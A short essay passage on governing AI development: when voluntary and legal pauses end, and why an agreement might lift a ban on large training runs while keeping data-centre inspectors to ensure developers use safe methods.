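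So voluntary pauses will probably end too early, and legal ones may end too late. How much a late ending matters depends on the source of the residual hazard. If the hazard comes from violators whom inspectors miss, keeping an institution after it is no longer needed wastes money and delays useful technology, but it doesn't make extinction more likely. If the hazard comes from the institution's own power, each extra year adds to the total risk, and keeping the institution indefinitely would eventually cancel the benefit of creating it.

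One precaution is to end an institution's powers at different times. Suppose an AI agreement includes a ban on large training runs, inspections of data centres and a right to punish violators. Its members could let the ban expire once researchers had shown how to build superintelligence safely, but keep the inspectors to check that every developer used the safe method. A small inspectorate would have fewer ways to become a tyranny than a body that could still forbid the technology, so its residual hazard would be lower.

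Some arrangement like this may be hard to avoid for AI, because a developer could skip the safe method to save money. If safe systems can protect everyone from unsafe ones, inspections can eventually end too. Otherwise, the ban may be temporary, but inspections will have to continue for as long as people can build unsafe systems.
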